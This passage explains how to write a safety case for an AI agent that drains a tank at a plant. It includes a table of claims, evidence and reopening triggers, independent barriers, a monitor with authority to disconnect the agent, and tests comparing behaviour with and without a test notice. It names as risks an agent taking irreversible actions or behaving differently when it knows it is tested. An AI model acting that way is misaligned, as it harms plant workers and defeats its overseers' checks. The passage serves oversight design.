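A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Writing out each assumption lets a reviewer challenge it. Littlewood and Strigini complain that engineers usually combine different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly. In their analysis, a good development record and a long failure-free test together justify more confidence than either does alone, but not dramatically more. So adding documents to a safety case won't make up for a missing barrier.

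For the tank, the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | What should reopen the case |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recognises irreversible actions on this site | Paired cases with the gate open and shut, using varied names for the valves | A new tank, pipe or controller setting |
| It checks before it acts | Decisions on live data, and the comparison with and without a test notice | A new model version, or any request to drain an untested batch |
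| The barriers stop its mistakes | The 24 logic cases, injected faults and valve test records | A bypass, or more overfill commands than the analysis assumed |
| The barriers don't fail together | Wiring drawings, and trials with each sensor stuck | A change that makes two barriers share a part |

The works can establish the last two claims much more firmly than the first two, so the permitted number of jobs should depend mostly on the last two. It should also assign someone to watch for the events in the right-hand column. That person should not be responsible for production targets and should have the authority to disconnect the agent.

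Misra and colleagues say that a pass in ADMITBench means only that one proposed action met one version of one plant's rules, and that it doesn't authorise anyone to deploy the agent. A safety case should be worded just as narrowly. For an agent that drains a tank, it should name the model version, the valve and the largest quantity the agent may drain, so that nobody treats it as permission to drain a different tank.
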